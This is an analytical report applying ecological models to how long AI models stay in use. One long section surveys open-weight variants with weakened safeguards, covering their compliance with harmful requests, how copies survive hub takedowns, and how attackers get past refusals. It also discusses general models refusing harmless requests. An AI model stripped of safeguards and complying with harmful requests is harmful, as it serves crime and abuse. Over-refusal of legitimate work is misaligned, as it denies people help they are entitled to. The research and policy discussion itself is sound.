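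Let *u*(*τ*) be the number of papers that adopt a model when it is *τ* years old. Trišović defines the time to peak, *τ*\*, as the age at which *u* is highest. The lifespan is the length of the period around the peak in which *u* stays at or above half its highest value. For example, a model that peaks at 400 papers a year has a three-year lifespan if it stays at or above 200 for three years, as does a model that peaks at 20 and stays at or above 10 for as long. This definition suits the study of specialised models because having a small community does not in itself shorten a model's measured lifespan.

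The yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović fitted a curve to each model's record. If the curve has a height of 1 at its peak, its formula is

*u*(*τ*) = 1 − *b*(*τ* − *τ*\*)²

where a larger *b* means a sharper rise and fall. The curve drops to one half at a distance of 1/√(2*b*) on either side of the peak, so the lifespan is √(2/*b*) years. The table applies this formula to Trišović's combined curves for models released in the same year. The lifespans are approximate, because the combined curves need not reach exactly 1.

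| Release year | Models | Age at peak (years) | *b* | Approximate lifespan (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.08 | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.1 |

When Trišović analysed the models individually, each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released in 2023 would last about 35% as long as one released in 2019.

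The evidence is weakest for the newest models. Those from 2023 had only three years of data, and a curve of this kind can pass exactly through any three points. Trišović also left out models that were still rising, which could exclude the most durable recent ones and make the rest seem shorter-lived. But 57 of the 62 models had already peaked, so this excluded few. The shortening was somewhat weaker but still clear among models with at least four or five years of data.

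These lifespans differ from the time a slot stays occupied in the equations. Each paper is a new project for which researchers choose a model once, so *u* measures how often they bring a model into new slots. A laboratory could use the same model for ten years but stop citing it after two. Trišović acknowledges that models built into standard software may get no citations, which would make older models in particular appear shorter-lived than they are.

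### Do fine-tuned models last less long?

Trišović estimates that fine-tuned models gained about 44% as many adoptions as base models, after allowing for release year, size and other characteristics. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, since it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Although fine-tuned models had fewer adoptions than base models, their lifespans did not clearly differ. The best estimate was that fine-tuned models lasted about a month less than base models from the same year, but the real difference could be anything from about five months less to three months more. A cruder comparison, which only separated models from before and after 2022, made fine-tuned models seem to last over six months less. This is probably because most of them came out in later years, when every kind of model had a shorter life.

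Another result seems worse for derivatives. Trišović ranked 26 models released before 2022 by retention, meaning a model's adoptions in 2025 as a share of adoptions in its best year. The top ten were all base models, led by RoBERTa Large at 79% and GPT-2 at 78%.

But there were very few fine-tuned models that could have made the list. Trišović does not give their number. Judging by what is known of the models, about three of the 26 qualify: MT-DNN, T0-XXL and mBART-50. If fine-tuning had no effect on retention, the chance that all three would miss the top ten is

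(16 × 15 × 14)/(26 × 25 × 24) ≈ 0.22

A top ten made up only of base models would therefore happen by luck more than 20% of the time. Even if the pool had five fine-tuned models, the chance would be about 7%.

The study's method of counting adoption also favours base models. When a researcher fine-tunes RoBERTa to sort medical records and publishes a paper about it, the study counts the paper as an adoption of RoBERTa. The new medical model may have no other users and no entry in the study. A base model can therefore keep a high score because researchers keep making new specialised models from it.

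The size of this effect is unclear. According to Trišović's appendix, roughly 0.41% of citing papers customise a model, which would make fine-tuning a small part of adoption. That seems low for models like RoBERTa, which researchers usually have to fine-tune before using them for a particular task.

Finally, "base" and "fine-tuned" do not correspond to "generalist" and "specialist". Two of the ten best-retained models are specialists trained from scratch. SciBERT, for scientific text, was at 52% of its peak, and CodeT5 Base, for computer code, was at 67%. Many of the study's fine-tuned models, such as FLAN-T5 and InstructGPT, are generalists tuned to follow instructions. The ranking is evidence that some models, including a few specialised ones, remain useful to researchers for six years, but not that specialists disappear sooner.

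### Six weeks of discussion

Discussions of open models often cite a much shorter figure. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) collected the records of 1.12 million models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024 and found that activity on a model lasted 43 days on average. Hugging Face repeated this in its March report as a mean "engagement duration" of about six weeks, and argued that developers need frequent updates to stay relevant.

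The figure is Choksi and colleagues' measure of how long people kept contributing to a model's discussion tab on Hugging Face, where they can ask questions, report problems and suggest changes. Only 8.5% of the models had any contributions. Those models attracted about two participants on average, so a great many must have had one or two comments and then nothing.

A lack of comments about a model can mean that nobody uses it or that it works. In one community that Choksi and colleagues examined, many of the comments came from people who had trouble running a new model on their own computers. Once someone has posted a solution, later users have less reason to comment.

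The hub's growth also lowers the average. Developers released about 15 times as many models in the last three months of the study as in the first three. A model from November 2024 could have at most about six weeks of recorded activity, even if people went on discussing it for years.

Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments typically peaked soon after the discussion began, fell sharply, and levelled off at a low rate after about 50 days. The decline was steeper for models with many contributors. A large community usually helps an ordinary open-source software project last because people keep changing the code, but a finished model gives outsiders little to work on.

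People may have stayed active after discussion of a particular model stopped. Choksi and colleagues describe "nomadic" communities that move from one release to the next. Their main example is the community around MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers. Comments increased on each new model and nearly stopped on the previous ones. They found similar movements among people interested in finance, art and role-playing.

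Interest in role-playing models lasted longer than discussion of any one of them, which is some of the best evidence for persistence by re-creation. But comments can't show whether people stopped using an older model when they began discussing a newer one, or whether the newer model had the same special abilities.

A few models kept a community of their own. Choksi and colleagues ranked models by adding up the number of different contributors each week over the whole period, which gave regular participation more weight than a brief rush. The top models included well-known base models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, but also OrangeMix, which one person made from the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw anime pictures. Another was Geneformer, a specialised model for analysing gene activity. Its maintainer answered users' questions, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes, which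 was unusual for a model on the hub. Specialised models can therefore hold people's attention for a long time, though these examples are a handful among more than a million models.

### When the task changes

A model can become less useful even if its weights don't change. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied the "shelf life" of fine-tuned judge models, which grade the answers of other AI models. According to Trišović's summary, judges trained on the answers of today's models graded the answers of newer models poorly.

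This is closer to habitat loss than to displacement, because the slots change and a smaller share of them suits the model. The judge would do worse even if nobody released a better one, because the material it has to grade no longer resembles its training data.

This problem affects some specialists more than others. A model that sorts letters for a clinic can stay as accurate as before if the letters and departments don't change, but one that detects malicious software or grades AI output works on material that people keep changing. Faster releases of general models should therefore shorten the useful life of grading models by changing the output they grade, while many other specialists would lose users only if a new release offered those users something better.

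### Old models that still lead the download charts

The hub's most-downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a specialised derivative that seems to contradict the idea of rapid obsolescence. Its developers fine-tuned this small model in 2021 to turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. In Friedman's snapshot it had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of all downloads among the top 3,000 models.

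Other old models also rank near the top. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in the August report, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire. Some of those 13 are probably older, because Hugging Face has no creation dates from before 2022.

If 255.4 million is the hub's usual 30-day figure, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received about 100 downloads a second. Most of these clearly came from programs. Longpre and colleagues argue that automatic software inflates the download figures of older models without meaningfully using them. Their example is vLLM, a program for running models. Its routine tests download OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and add to the count each time, although nobody wants the model's output.

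But an automatic download can also come from a working service, such as a company's search system starting a new server. A person has to press the button to like a model, but likes don't show whether it is still in use, because an abandoned model keeps the likes it has. Wu and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation between likes and downloads, at 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Scientific papers are a useful check on the download counts, because test scripts can add downloads but not papers. In 2025, XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, still had 66% as many adoptions as at its peak, and several other small models of its generation were above half. Some of the old models' downloads therefore probably reflect real use too. The papers can't show how much of the traffic for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is real use, because it was not among the 62 models.

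The model's task may explain its survival better than its speed of spread does. Comparing sentences has changed much less than writing code or answering difficult questions, and a very small model can do it cheaply. Switching is also awkward because the numbers one model produces are not compatible with another's, so a company that changes models has to process all its stored documents again. A few specialists like this could last for many years, while most others are forgotten within months.

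### A filter that removes long survival

To deal with automatic downloads, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They reasoned that this would capture real interest before automated traffic took over. This is a sensible way to compare developers' popularity across years, and they used it for many of their market share results.

The filter can't measure survival, because it stops counting each model's downloads when the model is a year old. Suppose two models each receive a million downloads a month, but users abandon the first after exactly a year and use the second for five years. The filter gives both models 12 million downloads. It would also exclude all of all-MiniLM-L6-v2's downloads in 2026, whether they came from tests or from working search systems.

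Longpre and colleagues defend the one-year limit partly by arguing that a better or more efficient version of a model is usually available by then. That may be true, but it leaves open whether users switch to the better version, so applying the limit assumes part of the answer to how long models are used.

Longpre and colleagues released their full dataset of weekly download records, which goes back to 2020, so other researchers can follow a model beyond its first year. They would still have to separate automatic tests from working applications. Counting at most one download per user per day reduces the effect of repeated requests from the same source, but does not show what users did with the model.

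### What faster releases do to lifespans

According to the equations, more frequent releases should raise the loss rate for all models, and specialists should decline before generalists. These data can test part of the first prediction. Trišović found that large and small models both had shorter lives in later years, as did models from universities and companies. This is consistent with newer models displacing older ones more quickly.

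They do not show that faster releases were the cause. Trišović used the year of release, and many other things changed between 2019 and 2023, including how many researchers used language models and what kinds of work they did. A stronger test would compare periods with many releases to periods with few within the same few years, but annual counts are too coarse for that. Trišović leaves the mechanism open.

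Testing the prediction that specialists decline first requires data on market share, which lifespans don't measure. Equal lifespans would not refute the prediction, since both kinds of model have the same loss rate in the equations. Trišović found that lifespans shrank by 19% per release year for fine-tuned models and 23% for base models. That comparison included only 15 fine-tuned models, many of them generalists, so the difference is too uncertain to support or contradict the prediction.

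## Do variants with weakened safeguards persist?

A better general model can take over a specialist's slot only if it will do the specialist's job. Developers train most general models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making explosives, and the models also refuse some harmless ones. A weakened-safeguard variant is a derivative that refuses less often than its base model. Some people want one for committing crimes, and others for writing erotic fiction, studying cybersecurity or avoiding a company's rules.

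Thousands of variants with weakened safeguards are on Hugging Face, and people keep making more. Surveys provide good evidence that they are available, but much weaker evidence of how many people use any particular one, or for how long.

### Three surveys, three definitions

10a Labs, an AI security company, published the most recent survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and collected everything from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 repositories, which GPT-5 sorted into original variants, compressed copies, merges, harmful datasets and false hits. For January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies.

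GPT-5 sorted the repositories only once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. It rejected 30% of the candidates as false hits, so the keywords matched loosely. 10a Labs reports no tests of whether the variants answered more requests. Collecting everything from prolific accounts may have made publishing look more concentrated than it is, because the search would miss more of the models from small accounts.

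*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a keyword search to find 8,608 repositories, up to September 2025. One keyword was "roleplay", so some of the repositories may hold ordinary character models with unaltered safeguards. Sokhansanj also tested 20 variants and five unmodified models with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the variants complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The 80.0% figure may not apply to all 8,608 repositories, because the selection of variants favoured large, recent models that appeared to have weakened safeguards.

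Many model cards don't mention safeguards but do name the parent model or the training data. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used this information to map the links among 17,104 language models, then trained a program to infer from a model's relatives whether it had safeguards. The program flagged 11,598 models as lacking them. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of these and confirmed that all were uncensored, although on average these models answered only 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for models with safeguards.

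The survey's count also includes base models that never had safeguards to weaken. One of these, an early Mistral model, had about 20 million downloads, so the survey's download figures are weak evidence about variants.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Models counted | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Share that are compressed copies | 74.5% | 47.5% | 67% |
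| Flagged models tested | 84 | 20 | None reported |

The surveys overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. The totals are also small compared with all of Hugging Face, which hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026 according to AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit. The 10a Labs total is about 0.4% of that. But the number of these variants is growing quickly. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 variants of one common type, up from about 600 in 2024.

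Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. This may be why a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's unsafe requests, while the other unmodified models complied with at most 18%.

### How much people use them

The repositories in Sokhansanj's survey were downloaded 43.1 million times in total, not many more than the 38.4 million for a single mainstream Qwen model. Compressed copies made up almost half of the repositories but received only 10.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj concluded that most of the copies were available but little used.

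That 10.1% is probably too low. The account with the most repositories received 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists the same account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Both percentages can be right only if most of that account's downloads were of uncompressed models, which is unlikely. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated repositories without a clear label as full precision, which probably misclassified many compressed copies.

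Applications are better evidence of use than downloads. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that ran a variant, recommended one or used one by default. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% were ambiguous, because people could use them for good or bad purposes. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and 16% were tools for processing documents.

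Lin and colleagues found a much lower malicious share. Two security professionals read the code and documentation of 1,045 GitHub projects and identified 229 that used an uncensored model. They judged most of these to have benign purposes and classed 14, or 6%, as malicious. Eleven of the 14 were for adult role-play and three for adult storytelling. One of the 14 was a chatbot that imitated Hitler and answered nearly all the racist prompts Lin and colleagues tried.

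The difference may reflect a real change in the months between the surveys, but the surveys also used different searches and definitions of "malicious". The 25% came from a classifier whose accuracy nobody measured. A GitHub project isn't necessarily in use, and the 1,643 projects averaged only about seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) each.

Lin and colleagues also examined 52 commercial websites and apps that used uncensored models. In mid-2025, 18 of them offered the same role-play model, built on Llama 2, a base model Meta had released two years earlier. This is the best evidence in the surveys that a single derivative of this kind stayed in use through many new releases, although a site can offer a model that few customers choose.

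### Do copies keep a variant available?

10a Labs argues that these variants last because other accounts publish compressed copies, which remain available when the original is deleted. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, and 10a Labs concludes that the models "persist regardless of upstream removal".

This is plausible, but 10a Labs measured how many copies existed, not how many survived a removal. One of the three largest copying accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it published. 10a Labs asserts that these copies persist elsewhere but does not report looking for them. One could test this directly by checking how many of those 936 variants are still on Hugging Face under another account.

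The number of copies also varies widely between originals. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Suppose a hub deletes every original, and each copy then has an independent 50% chance of removal. If half of the variants have two copies and half have three, about 81% survive. If half have none and half have five, the average number of copies is the same, but only about 48% survive.

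Those figures assume that removing one copy does not affect the others. Take a variant with three copies, each of which has a 0.5 probability of removal. If the removals are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

Now suppose that all three copies are on one hub, which has a 50% chance of banning this kind of variant and deleting them all, and otherwise leaves them alone. Each copy faces the same risk as before, but the chance that at least one survives is only 50%. Adding more copies to that hub would not change this. Moving one of the three to a second hub that decides independently, with the same odds, would raise the chance to 75%.

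The location of the copies therefore matters as much as their number. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of the five other platforms they checked. The rest may exist only on Hugging Face and on people's own computers.

The three largest copying accounts are also a weak point. Removing them would delete 4,205 copies and leave about 1.1 copies per original. 10a Labs calls redistribution the ecosystem's "narrowest point", which is in tension with its claim that redistribution makes the supply resistant to enforcement. Copying protects a variant if someone removes only the original, but protects it much less if a hub acts against all the copies.

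The closest thing to a real test involves models that generate images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 of these models, which had been downloaded more than 15 million times. Most were on one hub for image models, which banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. The hub deleted at least 50,000 models, and volunteers re-uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

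About one in ten of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, though there may have been more elsewhere. The volunteers had some warning of the ban, which gave them time to save copies. They re-uploaded the models under generic names, so anyone looking for a particular one needed a separate index. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

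### Making the same thing again

If every copy of a variant disappeared, someone could still make a similar one. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original variant, and 61% of them had published only one. Removing a few prolific producers would leave hundreds of others who have shown they can make one. New originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, as making them became easier.

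Developers of variants with weakened safeguards also move to newer base models. Sokhansanj found that bursts of new variants seemed to follow major releases of open models. Variants of Qwen rose from 16.6% of the total before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. 10a Labs found a similar shift. Models based on Chinese ones rose from 1% of new production in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed near half.

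There is stronger evidence that people keep re-creating variants with weakened safeguards than that individual variants stay in long-term use. If a hub deleted every such variant from 2024, others would remain, because people have already built new ones from later models.

### Refusal leaves a niche open

In the competition-colonization trade-off, the stronger competitor takes over the weaker one's slots. But a general model that refuses a request leaves that slot open to the variant, even if the general model is far more capable. The variant's position is better described as a reserved niche than as a trade-off.

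The difference is clear in the equations. Let *r* be the share of slots whose users need answers that general models refuse to give. If people with such needs can find a variant easily, variants settle at

*p* = *r*(1 − *m*/*c*)

which is the earlier result for a specialist with perfect search. With *m* at 0.1, any colonization rate above 0.1 is enough for them to survive. In the earlier two-species example, with the same loss rate, the weaker competitor needed a rate above 0.4 to survive alongside a rival that colonized at 0.2.

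These variants are also easy to find. Publishers usually put a variant's purpose in its name or description, so surveys could find thousands with a few dozen keywords. The strong but little-used models that Kahana and colleagues identified were harder to find because most of their model cards did not mention what they were good at.

If people use variants with weakened safeguards because general models refuse some requests, a general model that gets better at coding or medicine won't displace these variants unless it also refuses less. Unlike other specialised models, which are displaced as general models improve, these variants would be displaced mainly when developers changed their refusal policies.

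The commercial applications fit this explanation. Of the 52 that Lin and colleagues studied, 37 also offered closed models or models with safeguards. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also commissioned its own weakened variant. Companies would have little reason to offer both kinds of model if one were better for everything. But customers may also choose between them on price, and neither survey had data on which requests went to which model.

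General models can also fill part of this niche. The models with safeguards answered 19% of the harmful requests in Sokhansanj's tests and 23% in Lin and colleagues' tests. Users can also avoid refusals by changing their prompts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Someone who can get past the safeguards of a stronger general model has less need for a variant.

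The variants also compete with each other, and the trade-off might matter there. One family of variants appears in 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to a popular download service that lets developers install the family with a single command. Documentation for 43% of the applications mentions that service, while documentation for only 14% mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face. Developers began creating many more applications in mid-2025, months before the surge in new variants.

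Ease of installation therefore seems to affect which variants spread. This would be a competition-colonization trade-off only if the family that spreads fastest also performed tasks less well than its rivals. 10a Labs did not compare the families' quality.

### If general models refused less

Lin and colleagues used tags and descriptions to work out what developers intended the 11,598 uncensored models for. A model could have several purposes.

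| Purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

The table counts models, not users, but it suggests that much of the demand is for sexual fiction and conversation. Some of this is plainly harmful, such as the role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse that Lin and colleagues found on one paid service. But a general model could serve many of the other purposes without helping anyone commit a crime, for instance by writing fiction for adults or answering a nurse's question about an overdose.

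Suppose general models refuse the requests in 5% of all slots, and four-fifths of these requests are legitimate. With *c* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.1, variants hold half of the refused slots, or 2.5% of the total. If general models then start answering the legitimate requests and win all of the slots with such requests, variants keep only 0.5% of the total. The amount of harmful use has not changed, but it now makes up all of the variants' use, up from a fifth. A rising share of malicious applications could therefore result from general models becoming less restrictive, without any increase in abuse.

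In practice, some legitimate users would stay with their variant because they liked its style or did not want to switch. Many would also want to run a model privately on their own computer, which they could do with an ordinary open model if it refused less often.

Developers would still have to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. xAI deliberately allowed its video generator, Grok Imagine, to produce explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues found that it accounted for 12.7% of the discussion they sampled in explicit Reddit forums in November 2025. A permissive general product had entered the niche, but open models still dominated it. In December, people used Grok's image editor to make sexual images of others without their consent, and it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

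Variants with weakened safeguards would keep a niche even if refusal policies became more accurate, because some people would still make clearly harmful requests and others don't want companies to decide what models refuse at all. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards, for example, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

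One response is tamper resistance, training a model so that its safeguards survive later changes to its weights. Bengio and colleagues found that a small amount of further training could still undo the safeguards that current methods produce, and described protections for open-weight models as "immature". There has been some progress with image generators. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit material while allowing the model to learn from harmless images.

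Tamper resistance is much harder to rely on because people can copy weakened models. Even if it stops 99% of the people who try to weaken a model, the remaining 1% can publish their versions for everyone else. Tamper resistance may still delay the first weakened variant and reduce the number of new ones, which would matter most for models that people soon replace.

Developers can also filter harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Someone may still be able to stop the model from refusing, but its answers will be less useful. Bengio and colleagues considered this more robust, though it seems to work better for complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Filtering also makes the model worse at good uses of the same knowledge, such as fixing software vulnerabilities.

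Kamachee and colleagues give the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example of successful filtering. Its developer, Stability AI, trained version 1 on web images that included pornography and filtered out adult content for version 2. On the largest hub for such models, the researchers found 37,075 explicit derivatives of version 1 and only 186 of version 2.

Most of that difference reflects how few derivatives of any kind people made from version 2. Version 1 had 49 explicit derivatives for every 100 non-explicit ones, and version 2 had 20. These ratios imply about 75,700 non-explicit derivatives of version 1 and 930 of version 2, an 81-fold difference. Filtering may have cut the explicit share from about a third to a sixth. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce explicit images, and others complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles.

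They could do that because version 1 was still available. Filtering a new base model does not change the old one, so filtering works best when the new model is good enough in other ways that people switch to it.

### What hubs can do

Hubs can remove variants, make them harder to find or restrict who can download them. Hugging Face has faced increasing pressure to do more. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026) examined image tools that people could run directly on the site. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the tools it audited showed any evidence of moderation. These were hosted tools, not downloadable language models, but the question of what a hub should check before publishing applies to both.

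Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to Hugging Face to ask what review it had carried out before such tools went public. Engadget reported in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that the European Union and the UK were also taking steps to ban apps that digitally undress people.

A common objection to restricting these variants is that people who want one already have it or can get it elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that many people will not make much effort to find one, especially since a large number of those who create sexual deepfakes are minors. They compare this to online piracy, where one study concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find it.

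In the model, making variants harder to find lowers their colonization rate, *c*. If *c* falls from 0.2 to 0.125 while *m* stays at 0.1, variants survive, but their share of the niche drops from a half to a fifth. A hub can therefore reduce the use of these variants considerably without eliminating them. But the remaining users may be the most determined, and a determined criminal can do more damage than many casual users.

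### The case for leaving them available

Hubs also have to decide what counts as a harmful variant. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre said the police could use one to simulate possible attacks. Thieves can use the same models, and a hub can usually see only that a model was downloaded, not how it is used.

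As a compromise, a hub could restrict some variants to people who identify themselves and explain their purpose. But the hub would then have to decide which research is legitimate, and anyone who obtained the weights could republish them elsewhere. The developer who complained to NPR was already working to keep the removal tool available in case hubs took variants down.

Open weights also help safeguard research, because outside researchers can test how a modified model behaves. Developers don't always run these tests themselves. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of testing after harmful fine-tuning in the technical reports for ten popular open video generators. A developer could run such tests before release, or first offer the model through a monitored service, although the service may be expensive for a university or small company.

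In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, from filtering training data to monitoring models after release. They argue that progress depends on developers publishing their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. Stability AI's filtering is a useful case partly because the company said what it had filtered and outsiders could count the derivatives. Alibaba said it had filtered the data for its Wan 2.1 video model, but gave so little detail that Kamachee and colleagues couldn't tell why people still used the model so widely for explicit content.

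## Which other mechanisms could keep specialists in existence?

Variants with weakened safeguards can survive because general models refuse some requests, even if the variants don't reach new slots faster. Other specialists may also survive without the competition-colonization trade-off. Ecologists have several other explanations for how weaker species persist, and economists have one in which the makers of general and specialised models profit from each other.

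### Models that do different jobs

Species can coexist by using different resources, which ecologists call niche partitioning. Two plants whose roots reach different depths compete for water mostly with their own kind. If one becomes rare, its remaining members have plenty of water at their depth, so they multiply. Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, calls a mechanism "stabilizing" if it makes species limit their own growth more than their rivals', and argues that stable coexistence requires it. "Equalizing" mechanisms make rivals more evenly matched, which only reduces how much stabilization they need.

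Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, propose measuring how fast a species grows when it is rare and its rival is at its usual abundance. If each species can grow from rarity, neither can exclude the other. In their example, two annual plants produce *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ seeds each when uncrowded, and *α* is how much a plant harms the other species relative to its own. When species 1 is rare, its numbers multiply each year by

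*λ*₁/(1 + *α*(*λ*₂ − 1))

If *α* is 1, the formula reduces to *λ*₁/*λ*₂, and the species with fewer seeds dies out. If *α* is 0.55, a species with 8.1 seeds can survive against one with 11.9, because it grows by 16% a year when rare. But a species with 7.2 seeds still dies out against one with 12.8, because the larger the gap in seed numbers, the less two species can overlap if both are to survive.

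For AI models, *α* is roughly how much two models compete for the same slots. A contract-review model's growth slows as it fills the available slots at law firms, but it takes no slots from a coding model. As general models improve, the gap in ability widens, and a specialist needs a niche that overlaps less with theirs to survive.

Niche partitioning and the competition-colonization trade-off both predict that a model can grow when rare, so seeing that growth doesn't show which one is at work. The trade-off allows a specialist and a generalist to coexist in identical slots, but niche partitioning requires their slots to differ in some way that matters to users, such as task, hardware, price or privacy.

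Some evidence suggests that users choose different models for different needs. Fradkin compared two chat apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. SillyTavern mostly used DeepSeek and Claude but also sent substantial traffic to many less popular models, while Shapes Inc mainly used two cheap, fast models. *State of AI* (2026), a larger study of OpenRouter, found that users tended to choose closed models for high-value work and open models for large volumes of lower-value work. It found little relation between a model's price and its total use, and concluded that users respond weakly to price. But more expensive models are often better, which could hide a strong response to price.

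Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly revenue on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. Versions that were among the most capable when released typically lost half their share of revenue within 12 weeks, but the rate varied widely by task. Their share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, and it did not decline in translation. A specialist in translation may therefore face much less pressure from new releases than one in programming.

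Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the market share a general model version lost, so niches did not protect most general models from each other. But in a growing market, a version's use can stay steady while its share falls. Among leading versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower.

The study offers little direct evidence about derivatives. Zhang and colleagues grouped the models they could not match to independent test scores into a leftover category, which was mostly community fine-tunes and small models. It accounted for 27% of marketplace traffic in the first half of 2024 and between 3% and 19% afterwards. These figures leave out the fine-tuned models that many people run on their own machines.

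### A steady supply of replacements

A population can also look stable in a habitat where deaths outnumber births, if animals keep arriving from a better habitat that has a surplus. Ecologists call the first habitat a sink and the second a source. The ecologist Ronald Pulliam set out the theory in 1988. Someone who counted only the animals in the sink could easily conclude that the habitat suited them.

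For specialists, the source is the base model and the developers who keep fine-tuning it. Suppose they release *I* new specialists of some kind each month, and specialists fall out of use at rate *d*. The number in use, *n*, changes as

d*n*/d*t* = *I* − *dn*

and settles at *I*/*d*. If developers release 20 legal models a month and each stays in use for five months on average, *d* is 0.2 and about 100 are in use at any time. None of them has to win or keep enough users to last. If developers stopped, the number would halve every three and a half months.

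Under this mechanism, specialists persist because developers keep re-creating them, which requires developers who can keep making new versions cheaply. Estimates by Zhang and colleagues imply that a version keeps about 4% of its value after a year, while the know-how a developer carries into later versions keeps 50–61%. They studied developers of general models, but a specialist's developer can also reuse training examples and tests from one version to the next.

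A young population of models would fit this explanation. In the example, only 9% of the legal models in use would be more than a year old. But models may also be young in a niche that could sustain them, if developers replace them regularly. A more informative test would be to observe what happens when the supply of new models stops, for instance because a company closes the tool that developers used for fine-tuning. If the specialists were in a sink, their use should fall as fast as individual models normally disappear, whereas in a secure niche people should keep using the last versions until something better arrived.

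### Waiting for better conditions

A model can remain on a hub with no users, much as desert plants can survive dry years as seeds. This resembles the storage effect, in which species coexist because each does well at different times. Peter Chesson and Robert Warner described the effect in 1981 with a model of reef fish, in which long-lived adults keep their territory through bad years.

The same arithmetic works for slots. Suppose 90% of slots keep their model each month and users choose again in the other 10%. The specialist is rare. In a good month each of its users brings in three times as many new users as each user of the common model does, and in a bad month a third as many. The specialist's numbers multiply by

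0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

in a good month and by

0.9 + 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.933

in a bad one. After one of each, it has grown by 12%. If users chose again in every slot each month, the multipliers would be 3 and ⅓, which cancel out. Keeping users through bad months lets the specialist hold on to what it gained in good ones.

But if conditions never change, retaining users only slows a specialist's decline. If 90% of users stay each month and each specialist user always brings in 0.9 times as many new users as each user of the common model, the specialist's user count is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each month. It loses 1% a month, instead of the 10% it would lose without retention, and still dies out.

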